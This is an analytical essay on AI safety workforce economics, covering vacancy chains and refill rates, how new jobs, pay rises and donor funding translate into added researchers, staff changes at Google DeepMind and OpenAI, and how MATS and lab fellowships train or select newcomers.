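Ben's move from a frontier lab to a nonprofit opened a post at the lab, and Farah's move to the lab opened one at her university. Sociologists call this sequence a vacancy chain. It can end when an employer hires someone new to the field, such as Ana, the engineer from the bank, or when an employer leaves the post empty or divides its duties among the remaining staff.

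In *Chains of Opportunity* (1970), the sociologist Harrison White modeled such chains mathematically, following the vacancies as well as the people. In the example, people move from the university to the lab and from the lab to the nonprofit, while the vacancy moves the other way. We can't tell from Ben's move alone whether the nonprofit's new job added anyone to AI safety, because that depends on where the vacancy ended up.

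### How many posts employers refill

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often AI safety employers replace researchers who leave, so the best evidence comes from other kinds of work. German employers classify 56% of their vacancies as replacements for people who quit (Mercan and Schoefer, *Jobs and Matches*, 2020). This figure comes from a survey described in an earlier version of the paper (Schoefer and Mercan, 2019). Each year from 2000 to 2015, between 7,500 and 15,000 workplaces gave the reason for the last opening they had filled. About 35% of the openings were for permanent new jobs, and about 8% met a temporary rise in demand.

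The 56% is the share of openings that follow a departure, not the share of departures that lead to a hire, which is the refill rate. An employer that lost ten people, replaced two and created no new jobs would report that all its openings were replacements, but its refill rate would be 20%.

The second part of the study comes closer. Schoefer and Mercan used records from West German workplaces with at least 50 employees between 1993 and 2008 to test whether a workplace hired more people in years when more of its staff quit. They adjusted for lasting differences between workplaces and for changes that affected all of them in a given year. Each additional quit was associated with 0.74 to 1.0 additional hires, nearly all within the same year. The study's online appendix, *New Jobs and Old Jobs*, has estimates between 0.73 and 0.82.

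American data support the same conclusion. *Vacancy Chains*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, finds that workplaces often report no net change in employment for years at a time, even though people keep quitting. That is hard to explain unless these workplaces replace almost everyone who leaves.

AI safety employers may well replace fewer people. More than half of the technical organisations on McAleese's list have five people or fewer, far below the German study's minimum of 50. A nonprofit that small might drop a project when its lead researcher leaves. The German figures also count any hire as a replacement. If Ben's lab used his salary to hire an engineer for its product team, a study of this kind would record one quit and one hire, even though AI safety had lost a post.

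It can even be unclear whether a post still exists. *No Vacancies?* (2016), a paper on how people move between jobs inside organisations, notes that vacancy models assume positions are narrowly defined and exist separately from the people in them. Many firms no longer define jobs that way, and research teams probably fit the assumption worse than most. If Ben leaves a lab that built a team around his ideas, the lab might give his budget to a colleague with different ideas, and it would be hard to decide whether it had refilled his post.

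### From refill rates to entrants

Suppose funders pay for 100 new jobs, and employers fill 60 with transfers and 40 with entrants. Employers refill 80% of the posts that transfers leave, in the same proportions.

The 60 transfers leave 60 posts, of which employers refill 48. About 19 of those go to entrants and 29 to further transfers, who leave 29 more posts. Employers refill 23 of these and hire about 9 more entrants. If every chain of moves runs to its end, the 100 new jobs bring in 77 entrants and leave 23 posts that nobody fills.

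The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let m be the share of hires who are transfers, r the refill rate, and E the average number of entrants that one new job eventually brings in. The new job goes to an entrant with probability 1 − m, and the chain ends. With probability m it goes to a transfer, whose old employer refills the vacated post with probability r. A refilled post is filled in the same way as the new job, so it also brings in E entrants on average.

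E = (1 − m) + m × r × E

Moving the last term to the left gives E × (1 − mr) = 1 − m, and therefore

E = (1 − m) / (1 − mr)

If 60% of hires are transfers, each new job brings in on average 0.4 entrants when employers refill none of the posts that transferring researchers leave, 0.77 when they refill 80% of them, and exactly 1 when they refill them all. With every post refilled, each chain of moves continues until an employer hires an entrant.

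| Share of hires who are transfers | No posts refilled | Half refilled | 80% refilled | All refilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1 |

So new jobs can add many people even when a high share of hires are transfers. Going by Barnes's list of researchers who moved to Anthropic, transfers might make up as much as half of the company's safety staff. At that share and a refill rate of 80%, each new job would still bring in 0.83 entrants. The refill rate matters much more when nearly all hires are transfers, as they may be for the most senior research posts.

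The weakest assumption is that employers fill vacated posts from the same mix of people as new ones. Suppose a new senior job has a 90% chance of going to a transfer, but employers promote juniors into the senior posts that open up, so the remaining vacancies are junior. If transfers fill only 30% of those and the refill rate is still 80%, the senior job brings in about 0.76 entrants instead of the 0.36 implied by the assumption. If Ben's employer promotes his junior colleague, it creates an opening that Ana might be able to fill, whereas hiring somebody as experienced as Ben leaves another employer with a senior vacancy.

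The formula also leaves out hiring delays. If the lab takes eight months to hire Farah and the university takes another eight to hire Ana, the nonprofit's new job adds nobody until 16 months after Ben moves.

New jobs can also stop other employers from creating jobs, by making recruitment harder or by using money that would have gone elsewhere. Schoefer and Mercan reviewed 15 earlier studies and found that employers in the same area hardly cut their hiring in the short run when others hired more. In their own model, one vacancy leads on average to a chain of 1.88 vacancies, including itself, but only about 1.37 if other employers create fewer new jobs in response. According to the Philadelphia Fed's summary of *Vacancy Chains*, if firms are keen to replace people who quit, vacancies at some firms instead lead to more hiring at others, until recruiting becomes too expensive.

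These results may not carry over to a field that depends on a few large donors. If a grant to a new nonprofit means that another gets nothing, the second may close a post when the first opens one. Schoefer and Mercan quote a related objection that the economist Robert Hall made to an earlier study of vacancy chains. If unemployment stays constant, somebody must lose a job whenever an unemployed person finds one, so the chain doesn't end when an unemployed person is hired. Ana's arrival makes the AI safety field larger only if the money for her salary doesn't come from another researcher's salary.

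### Entrants who would have come anyway

Some of the 77 entrants would have moved into AI safety without the new jobs. If half would have, the obvious correction is to halve 0.77, which leaves 0.38 people added per new job.

But this correction can subtract too much. It removes Dev, the physicist with two possible employers, because he would have entered the field either way. But the nonprofit he turns down still has a post to fill, and may hire someone who would otherwise have gone into finance. Subtracting Dev without counting that person assumes the post stays empty.

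The formula can include this by treating Dev like a transfer, since both leave an opening elsewhere. If 60% of hires are transfers and half of the entrants would have come anyway, 80% of hires leave an opening. If employers fill 80% of those openings from the same mix, each new job adds 0.2 / (1 − 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.56 people.

Even 0.56 may be a little low, because an employer that loses its first choice before the job starts often has a second choice ready. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so someone else would almost certainly have taken a place that Dev turned down. The lower figure, 0.38, is right if nobody else ever fills the jobs people like Dev would have taken. A job might go unfilled if an organisation had wanted to create it only for him. These estimates are illustrative, since nobody has measured either the refill rate or the share of entrants who would have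 come anyway.

### Google DeepMind after Irving

Google DeepMind's safety team grew in the year Geoffrey Irving left for the UK institute. The team reported growing by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in 2024 up to August, when it said it had 30 to 50 people, depending on who was counted. If it had 40, it had grown by about 11 people in 2024.

That doesn't show that anyone replaced Irving. His Scalable Alignment Team and the company's Alignment team had by then become a single larger group for AGI safety and alignment, so his old post probably no longer existed in the same form. The company might also have hired all those people even if he had stayed. In a team growing that fast, an outsider can't tell a refilled post from a new one.

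The research Irving had worked on continued. According to Hogarth, he is best known for debate, a proposed way of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a less capable judge decides which one is right. Shah and Farquhar (2026) say in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that Google DeepMind's oversight researchers spend most of their effort on versions of debate. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) also advertise several roles across all the team's research areas.

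So losing a prominent leader did not shrink the team for long, if at all. Google could afford to replace him and evidently wanted the work to continue, but a university group that lost its only alignment professor might have no one left to do the hiring.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power, according to the technology news site TNW. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the team until May 2024, when they both left and OpenAI dissolved it. OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October, when the team's leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.

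Kokotajlo said that some of the Superalignment team members who stayed at OpenAI had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). He also estimated that about 16 of roughly 30 safety staff remained, but that figure covers only the original 30 and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired afterwards, so it doesn't show how many of the vacancies were filled. If the company had recruited ten new researchers, about 26 people would have been doing the work, even though about 14 had left.

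Leike's new job at Anthropic can't by itself explain the dissolution, because OpenAI could have appointed another leader and kept the team. Kokotajlo thought people were "individually giving up" as the company concentrated on products. He is a critic of OpenAI and said he couldn't speak for everyone who had resigned. OpenAI told Goldman it was proud of its safety record. But if Kokotajlo is roughly right, much of the loss came from OpenAI's own priorities and shouldn't be blamed on employers that created safety jobs elsewhere.

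Recruitment by other employers and cuts by the original employer are hard to separate completely as causes of a lost post. Some of the researchers might have stayed without attractive offers from elsewhere, and a company may find it easier to dissolve a team that has already lost its leaders. The best evidence would be what the employer did after each departure. If it advertised the post, kept its budget and struggled to find a successor, the loss was probably due to another employer hiring the researcher away. If it gave the budget to another team, it chose to cut the post.

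This distinction changes how many people a new job adds. Suppose Ben's lab is about to close his team, and he will go back to ordinary software engineering unless another safety employer hires him. If a nonprofit creates a job for him, the field has one more researcher than it would have had, even though Ben is a transfer and the lab never refills his old job. Applying the formula here would wrongly attribute the loss of that old job to the nonprofit's hiring.

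Job cuts can also make it harder for newcomers to enter the field. Cohen extended vacancy-chain models to include the founding and closure of organisations, and an analysis of job mobility in one industry generally supported the theory. When an organisation closes, its former staff can take vacancies elsewhere that might have gone to others. If a lab cut ten alignment posts, the next nonprofit with an opening might hire one of those ten researchers instead of Ana.

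### Reorganisations at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026 without having lost the team's staff to another employer. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved all seven employees to other teams and gave their leader, Joshua Achiam, the title of chief futurist. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists him among the people who had left the company by August.

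Whether AI safety lost seven posts when OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team depends on what the team did. TNW describes it as the successor to Superalignment, which suggests a group of alignment researchers. Platformer says OpenAI created it to promote the company's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* calls Achiam the former head of the Alignment team and quotes a job advert for that team, which does technical research. This article seems to mix up two teams with similar names. If Platformer's description is right, much of Mission Alignment's work was communication, and closing it may have removed little or no research.

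OpenAI also lost senior safety staff that summer. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams there, left in July, Axios reports. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also announced his departure. His interim replacement was Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams at the company, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. By August, OpenAI was calling her its head of safety.

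OpenAI therefore seems to have refilled Heidecke's post quickly. But Jain already worked there, so the company may now have her old post to fill, or it may have divided her previous work among other staff. An internal promotion continues the chain of vacancies without bringing anyone in, so filling a senior post can hide a lower one that is left unfilled.

Accounts differ on what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophes. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had assigned responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated that report, but then added OpenAI's denial that it had disbanded the team. The company said it had strong research leaders in each area, all reporting to Jain. Neither account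 gives a headcount, so the same people may be doing the same work under different managers, or the effort may be smaller.

### What a move can change when the headcount doesn't

A transfer can matter even if the number of researchers in the field doesn't change. Schoefer and Mercan cite a 1988 study of vacancy chains by the economist George Akerlof and two colleagues. The number of jobs in these chains is fixed, and the benefit comes from people moving to jobs that suit them better. Ben may do better research at the nonprofit than he did at the lab, and Farah may do better research with the lab's computers than she could at her university.

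Access to models is one reason to prefer a lab. Researchers there can study and change systems that outsiders may never see. Shah and Farquhar describe how interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind helped add probes to Gemini to catch misuse. Probes are small detectors that read a model's internal activity. A nonprofit could develop a similar probe on a freely available model, but it couldn't install one in Google's products.

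A government institute can have access to models from more than one company. Hogarth reports that nine leading AI companies agreed in 2023 to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release, and that the UK institute had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024. Irving probably lost some influence over how Google trained its models when he left, but he joined an organisation that could compare models from several companies.

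He also gained independence from the company whose models he was assessing. Under OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026, its safety teams were to report to Mia Glaese, an executive in charge of both research and safety, according to Engadget. That may give safety staff more influence over how OpenAI builds its models, but it also means the same executive has to weigh their objections against research progress. A government institute has no model of its own to launch, although it has some reason to stay on good terms with companies that let it test theirs.

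Employers also differ in what they let researchers publish. Kokotajlo told Goldman about a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of safety research, including tools that outsiders can use to study its open models, but Shah and Farquhar say its recent experiments on debate and most of the team's work on developing safeguards remain unpublished. Unpublished work can make Google's own models safer, but researchers elsewhere can't check it or build on it. Governments also keep some information secret. When the UK published a paper on AI risks that included previously classified information, Hogarth called it an "unusual decision".

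A move can affect junior researchers at organisations other than the old and new employers. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's team has advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years. In early 2025, the team estimated that about 10 of its members did substantial mentoring outside the company and had supervised around 50 outside researchers over the previous year, or about five each. If one of those ten took a job that left no time for mentoring, about five people a year would need another supervisor, even if Google filled the post the next day. A move can also increase mentoring. If Ben's lab had kept him too busy to train anyone and the nonprofit gives him three juniors, his move could add more to the field's research within a few years than the lab loses by leaving his old post empty.

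## Whether higher pay brings people in or moves them across

A nonprofit can offer a higher salary to hire Ben, the researcher at a frontier lab, or Ana, the engineer at the bank. Each compares the offer with their current pay. A good enough offer brings Ana into AI safety, but it only moves Ben from one safety employer to another.

Now suppose every safety employer, including Ben's lab, raises pay by 20% at once. The nonprofit becomes much more attractive to Ana but no more attractive to Ben. Pay differences between safety employers therefore mostly move people across, while raising safety pay relative to pay in other work brings people in. When a single employer raises its salaries, it does some of both. It could truthfully report that better pay solved its recruitment problem even if everyone it hired came from other safety employers.

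Pay outside AI safety changes too. Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher $250 million over four years, according to *Academia and the "AI Brain Drain"* (2026), an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders on Schneier on Security. One year of that package would cover about 70% of the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget. Hardly anyone gets such an offer, but if AI companies also raise pay for ordinary engineers, a safety employer has to spend more just to keep its current staff.

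### What the UK institute pays

The AI Security Institute's limit of £145,000 for staff below its senior leaders is a poor guide to what a researcher there earns. Its advert *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, which closed in June 2026, was for a team studying why advanced models are becoming harder to evaluate. The institute expected to hire at Level 4 of its pay scale (£85,000 to £95,000), or possibly at Level 5 (£105,000 to £115,000) for exceptional candidates. Only Level 7 reaches £145,000. About half of a Level 4 salary is a technical allowance, and the employer's pension contribution, about £12,800 a year, is based only on the other half.

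The New York Times reports that many of the institute's staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Such packages may cover several years and include shares, so we can't compare them directly with a salary. But even $2 million spread over four years would be about four times the top of Level 4. The sacrifice can be much larger if the shares rise in value. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, joined the institute and then sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of May 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion.

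These cases show that the institute can attract some people from the labs without matching their pay. We can't tell from them how many others turned the institute down, because people who chose a lab's higher pay aren't among the institute staff whom reporters interview.

The advert invited applications from people with experience in AI safety or in other work on large language models. It listed a fellowship such as MATS as useful but not essential. A salary of £85,000 may well be a rise for someone finishing a fellowship or a temporary university post, but it would probably be a large cut for Ben. The institute's pay therefore probably attracts newcomers and academics more than people at the labs, apart from those with strong reasons to accept less.

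### Reasons to accept less

One such reason is the freedom to publish. Schneier and Sanders cite studies that found that industry research jobs that allow publication attract people at salaries about 20% lower than comparable jobs that forbid it. At that rate, a £95,000 job with the freedom to publish could compete with a £119,000 job without it. This might matter to someone at a lab that keeps much of its research private, but a 20% difference is far too small to explain why anyone would give up millions. Those people must care much more about reducing the risks of AI, or about serving in government for a while, than about publishing.

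When people are drawn to a job partly because they care about the work, it is harder to predict what a pay rise would do. Those who care most may already have joined at existing salaries, in which case the people still outside the field would need a lot more money to join. But some of them may care just as much and be unable to afford the move because they have children or a mortgage, and a modest rise could be enough to bring them in.

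A reader of the essay, who had left an elite American university for a large industrial research organisation, thought academics move to the labs to work at the cutting edge as well as for the money. The reader had found that teams in industry cooperated more than research groups at the university did.

Schneier and Sanders report that studies point to a sharp rise in AI researchers moving from universities to industry. They cite a 2025 paper that modelled these moves with data from nearly seven million publications. It found that researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were 100 times more likely to move to industry the next year than ten-year veterans with average citations. That ratio compares two extreme groups and doesn't show how many people left, since annual chances of 10% and 0.1% would give the same ratio as 1% and 0.01%.

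The effect on AI safety depends on what these people did before and what they do next. If Farah, from the university alignment group, and a colleague who studies computer vision both join a lab's safety team, only the colleague is new to the field. If both go to build products instead, the field loses only Farah. Either way, the university may lose a potential supervisor, so high pay at the labs can add safety researchers now but reduce the number who finish training a few years later.

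Schneier and Sanders think universities should raise pay for graduate students and postdocs and limit raises for prominent professors, instead of trying to match technology companies' salaries. That makes sense if universities mainly need to attract newcomers. But if AI safety is short of supervisors, the field could lose more when one alignment professor leaves than it gains from slightly better stipends.

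### How extra money divides between people and pay

Economists measure the response to pay with the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which the number of available workers rises when pay rises by 1%. If a 10% rise in pay for AI safety researchers brought 5% more people into the field, the elasticity would be 0.5.

Let L be the number of people working on AI safety, w their average pay, S total spending on their salaries and ε the elasticity. If the elasticity is the same at every level of pay, then

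L = A × w^ε

where A is a constant that reflects everything else that affects supply, such as how many people care about the risks. Spending is the number of people multiplied by their pay:

S = w × L

The first equation gives w = (L/A)^(1/ε). Putting this into the second shows that spending is proportional to L^((1 + ε)/ε). Headcount is therefore proportional to spending raised to the power ε/(1 + ε), and pay is proportional to spending raised to the power 1/(1 + ε). The results for a 50% rise in spending are below.

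| Elasticity of supply | Increase in people | Increase in pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (nobody can join) | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 31% |
| 1 | 22% | 22% |
| 2 | 31% | 14% |
| 5 | 40% | 7% |

Much of the money can go into raising salaries rather than adding researchers, because people who were already in the field and would have stayed anyway also get the increase. An employer who has to offer £110,000 instead of £100,000 to attract one more researcher may soon have to pay the same to the ten it already has.

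The calculation assumes that employers pay only as much as they need to fill their posts, which is doubtful for junior posts. If good applicants are already waiting at current salaries, as MATS's waiting list suggests, an employer can hire more people without raising pay, and the elasticity is very high until the suitable applicants run out. For experienced supervisors, the elasticity may be close to zero within any one year.

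A single labor supply elasticity for the whole field can mislead. Suppose the elasticity is 5 for juniors and 0.5 for supervisors, and funders spend 50% more on pay for each group. The number of juniors rises by 40%, while the number of supervisors rises by only 14% and their pay by 31%. If each supervisor had three juniors before, the average is now about 3.7.

Nobody seems to have measured any of these elasticities for AI safety. The evidence comes from older and much larger fields.

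### Physicists' pay during the defence build-up

Governments can increase research spending much faster than universities can train scientists, so these increases are a useful test. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) used American survey data on wages to examine how scientists' pay changed when federal research and development spending rose. The data ran from 1968 to 1994, according to Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999). Pay rose significantly, especially in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Civil, mining, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defence, didn't get these rises, so a general increase in engineers' pay is unlikely to explain the result.

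In 2001, the economist Paul Romer singled out the period from 1980 to 1984, when federal research spending rose by 11% as a share of the economy. Goolsbee's estimates imply that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5%. With these numbers, the formula gives elasticities of about 0.7 and 1.1. These figures are very rough, because the formula requires the growth in all spending on physicists' salaries, and federal research spending is a poor substitute.

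Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30 to 50% too high, because they ignore the rise in pay. If AI safety funders made an error of that size, a programme they expected to add 100 researchers would add 67 to 77.

Studies of individual employers can easily miss this effect. Van Reenen (2022), in *Innovation and Human Capital Policy*, explains that studies usually compare organisations within the same period, so a rise in pay that affects all of them drops out of the comparison. A study of AI safety nonprofits could similarly find that those with new grants hired more people than those without, without detecting that both groups were paying more for the same researchers.

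A later Dutch study, Lokshin and Mohnen's *Do R&D tax incentives lead to higher wages for R&D workers?* (2012), also found that some of the money went into pay. It used company data from 1997 to 2004, when the government changed its tax support for research staff several times. A 10% increase in the share of wages that the scheme covered raised pay by about 2% in the short run and 2.4% in the long run. If workers had been scarce only at first, the effect should have shrunk as more of them arrived. But employees may have bargained for part of their company's tax saving, in which case the result is weak evidence of how many people were available.

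Goolsbee's result probably applies more to senior alignment researchers than to engineers. Safety employers are the main employers of alignment researchers, as defence was for some kinds of engineers, so more safety funding can push up researchers' pay. For an engineer like Ana, safety employers compete with banks and software companies that employ far more people. A few hundred extra safety jobs would hardly change what engineers earn, so safety employers could probably fill them at the going rate, though that rate may be high.

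### When one donor doubles its budget

Goolsbee also found that government funding raised costs for companies that received none of it. David and Hall (2000), in *Heart of Darkness*, show why with a simple model in which the number of researchers is fixed, so more public spending must raise pay and reduce the number of researchers at private companies.

In a hypothetical example for AI safety, there are 600 researchers and nobody else can join the field. Labs spend £50 million a year to employ 500 of them, and a donor gives nonprofits £10 million a year to employ the other 100, so everyone earns £100,000. The donor then doubles its grants to £20 million, while the labs keep their budgets the same. The same 600 researchers now share £70 million, so pay rises to about £117,000. At that salary, the nonprofits can afford 171 researchers and the labs only 429.

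The organisations the donor funds would gain 71 researchers, but all of them would come from labs. If the labs raised their budgets to keep these people, the organisations would gain fewer than 71 and pay would rise further. A university that could not match the higher pay would lose staff to both the labs and the funded organisations.

Even if subsidies don't add researchers, they could pay for more equipment. Romer considered this argument but noted that American universities spent only 5 to 7% of their research budgets on equipment. AI safety groups may spend a much larger share on computing. Spending on computers or AI agents doesn't push up researchers' pay in the same way, and it may let each researcher do more, provided somebody has time to check the results.

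### What it costs to change a scientist's subject

A funder could also try to avoid competing for safety researchers by paying scientists in other fields to work on AI safety, as the UK institute's Alignment Project may do. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used data from the National Institutes of Health, which funds biomedical research, to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists study.

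The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. Myers measured how closely each scientist's earlier publications matched the topic and looked at who applied. If scientists whose work is far from the topic apply only when a lot of money is available, that shows how much money it takes to get them to change direction.

In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), a summary of his own research, Myers estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work would take roughly $4 million in expected funding, much more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant. An earlier draft of the research, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), similarly found that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a small difference in practice, took four times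 the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

Myers also compared winners and losers whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their work moved closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

The Alignment Project's average of £450,000 is about $600,000 at The New York Times' exchange rate, or 15% of Myers's $4 million. If his estimate carried over directly, the project would mostly attract people whose work was already close to alignment. Some might change little more than how they describe their work. As an example of how common such relabelling can be when money depends on it, Romer says American tax authorities were rejecting 20 to 30% of the spending that companies claimed under a research tax credit.

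But moving a researcher into AI safety probably costs less. Myers's $4 million is funding for a laboratory, not personal pay, and a biomedical professor who changes subject may need new equipment and staff with different training. A machine-learning researcher can often study deception in language models with the same computers and much of the same code. A mathematician needs even less equipment, though she may spend a year learning which alignment problems matter. The result on fading is more likely to apply to AI safety, because scientists in any subject can return to their old questions when a grant ends.

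Myers's published paper finds that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost. He also suggests that a funder could pay scientists to change direction without expecting papers at once, and says he knows of no grant that does this. In AI safety, such a grant might pay for a professor to spend a year at an alignment group, which could produce a supervisor much sooner than training a graduate would.

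### Why supply responds over years

A higher salary can move an existing researcher within weeks, but it can't produce a new one that quickly. Suppose the elasticity of the supply of researchers with respect to pay is 0.5 in the first year and 2 after several years. A permanent 50% rise in spending on salaries at first gives the field 14% more people, each earning 31% more. After several years, the field has 31% more people than before the rise, each earning 14% more. The same money gradually buys more research because newcomers arrive and pay falls partway back.

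Universities can slow the entry of new people into a field when pay rises. Romer points out that students know little about future salaries, and that a university with a fixed number of science teachers may respond to extra demand by making science degrees harder to finish. Among white students in America in the 1990s, 9% started university planning to study engineering, but only 5% graduated in it. The number of computer science degrees was about the same in the early 1990s as in the early 1980s, although personal computers had spread in between.

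Immigration responds faster. In 1993, 40% of people in the United States with an engineering doctorate were foreign-born, and David and Hall call migration the main quick source of trained researchers. But immigration helps a country more than a worldwide field, because an alignment researcher's move from Toronto to the UK institute is still a transfer.

AI safety can grow faster than physics could in the 1980s because many of its recruits already know how to program and train models, and may need only a fellowship rather than a doctorate. The supply of engineers could therefore respond fairly strongly to higher pay within a year, even if the supply of people who can lead alignment research takes much longer to respond.

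A field can also train too many people. David and Hall describe how large government programmes such as Apollo caused pay to overshoot its long-run level, so students may have chosen their careers during a boom that ended before they qualified. This was hard on the students, but other employers could hire the extra scientists for less. AI safety might keep fewer of the extra people it trains, since an engineer who can't find a safety job can usually find a better-paid one elsewhere.

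### Donations from Anthropic's staff

Shares owned by Anthropic's staff may be the largest new source of money for AI safety. The company's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and other employees have also pledged shares. Transformer put the co-founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion in February 2026. If their stakes stayed the same, the pledges would be worth roughly $90 billion at a valuation of $900 billion.

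Much of this money isn't available yet. In spring 2026 Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing, which would make it easier for staff to sell their shares, but it had not committed to one. Private sales can release some money without a listing. The co-founders' pledges aren't legally binding, their value depends on the share price, and the donors may give much of the money to other causes.

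Suppose a tenth of the $37.8 billion, or about $3.8 billion, goes to AI safety salaries, and the field now spends $300 million a year on salaries for 1,000 people. Both assumptions are invented to show how the formula works, and the result depends heavily on how fast the donors spend.

| | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Over ten years: extra people | 310 | 730 |
| Over ten years: extra years of work | 3,100 | 7,300 |
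| Over two years: extra people | 940 | 2,770 |
| Over two years: extra years of work | 1,900 | 5,500 |

Spending the money over two years buys less work in total because it raises pay more. At an elasticity of 0.5, average pay would nearly quadruple. The real difference between fast and slow spending is probably larger than in the table, since the elasticity should be lower over two years than over ten. Donors who expect the most dangerous AI systems within two or three years might still prefer to spend quickly, because work done in 2035 would come too late.

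Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, has had a more encouraging experience than the lower elasticity implies. According to Hazell, its former grantmaker, its grants for technical AI safety rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, with about the same impact per dollar. If the whole field's spending had grown 3.5 times at an elasticity of 0.5, each dollar would have paid for less than half as many people as before. But Coefficient Giving funds only part of the field so, like the donor in the invented example, it could have paid for many more researchers by drawing some of them away from other employers. It was also judging its own grants, some of which may have paid for computing rather than researchers.

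A sudden increase in funding can also cause trouble when it ends. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then kept it roughly flat. In *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) found that the rapid rise and the slowdown after it caused substantial problems for researchers looking for work and funding. When an agency makes fewer awards, researchers submit more applications, which takes up reviewers' time. AI safety has perhaps 60 grantmakers worldwide, so it could cope even less well with a surge in applications. The field already had one sharp funding reversal in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable Future Fund.

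Freeman and Van Reenen recommend steady growth, with temporary funding to keep projects going when the budget falls. They would also choose a younger researcher over an older one when their proposals are equally good, because the younger one has more years left to use what the grant teaches them. Anthropic's donors could follow both recommendations by promising modest grants for ten years and paying for newcomers' training in the first few, but the newcomers would need supervisors from the start.

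Some of those supervisors could come from Anthropic. A researcher who has sold enough shares no longer needs a lab's salary, and might take a £90,000 job at the UK institute or start a nonprofit. Either move would be a transfer, and Anthropic would have a post to fill. Others might retire, in which case the company's success would fund new safety jobs but also lead some of the people best able to do them to stop working.

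## Whether training programmes produce researchers or select them

Donors who want to bring newcomers into AI safety can fund fellowships as well as jobs. Suppose Ana, the engineer from the bank, spends three months on a fellowship and then gets a research post at a government institute. The fellowship may have taught her what she needed for the post, or it may have selected an engineer whom the institute would have hired anyway. Her career looks the same from outside in both cases, so a donor can't use a list of former fellows with good jobs to tell which happened.

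### How a MATS fellowship works

A MATS fellow works full-time on a research project for 10 to 12 weeks. MATS's *Autumn 2026* promises at least an hour a week with a mentor and more frequent contact by message. Mentors may work at a lab such as Anthropic or a nonprofit such as Redwood Research. Most fellows also meet a MATS research manager every week. Fellows usually submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

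Mentors organise the work differently. Anthropic mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows have about a week to try some out before stating their preferences. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical group in Berkeley, are close to being temporary junior employees, because they work in its offices and typically spend a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

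Fellows who do well can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and MATS has recently accepted roughly 80% of applicants. Much of the training may happen during this extension, since a year of supervised research could more plausibly change someone's prospects than 12 weeks could. After a shorter extension in 2024, many fellows told MATS that it was often the only stage at which they produced work an outsider could judge.

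For its winter 2027 cohort, MATS offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food. The stipends and computing alone would cost about $5 million for a cohort of 120.

Labs now run their own fellowships. More than 200 people have taken part in Anthropic's four-month programme since early 2025. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes a similar programme at OpenAI, due to run from September 2026 to February 2027. OpenAI's staff will mentor the fellows, who won't have access to its internal systems. Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, across about 20 programmes, most of them much less well known than MATS.

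### Where the fellows go

MATS's 2024 alumni survey found that 78% of respondents were working on alignment. It had 72 respondents, a response rate of 46%, which implies that about 157 people received it. The true share could therefore be anywhere from 36%, if none of the other 85 worked on alignment, to 90%, if all of them did. It was probably below 78%, because people who have left a field probably answer such surveys less often.

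The 78% also combines the 49% or so of respondents who had a job or internship in alignment or a related area with the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. Independent researchers are part of the field while their funding lasts, but no employer has created a post for them. About five months after the 2024 MATS extension ended, MATS followed up 18 of the 36 fellows who had done it. A third of them were researching independently and three had no job. MATS said this was partly because there were fewer safety posts than researchers who wanted them.

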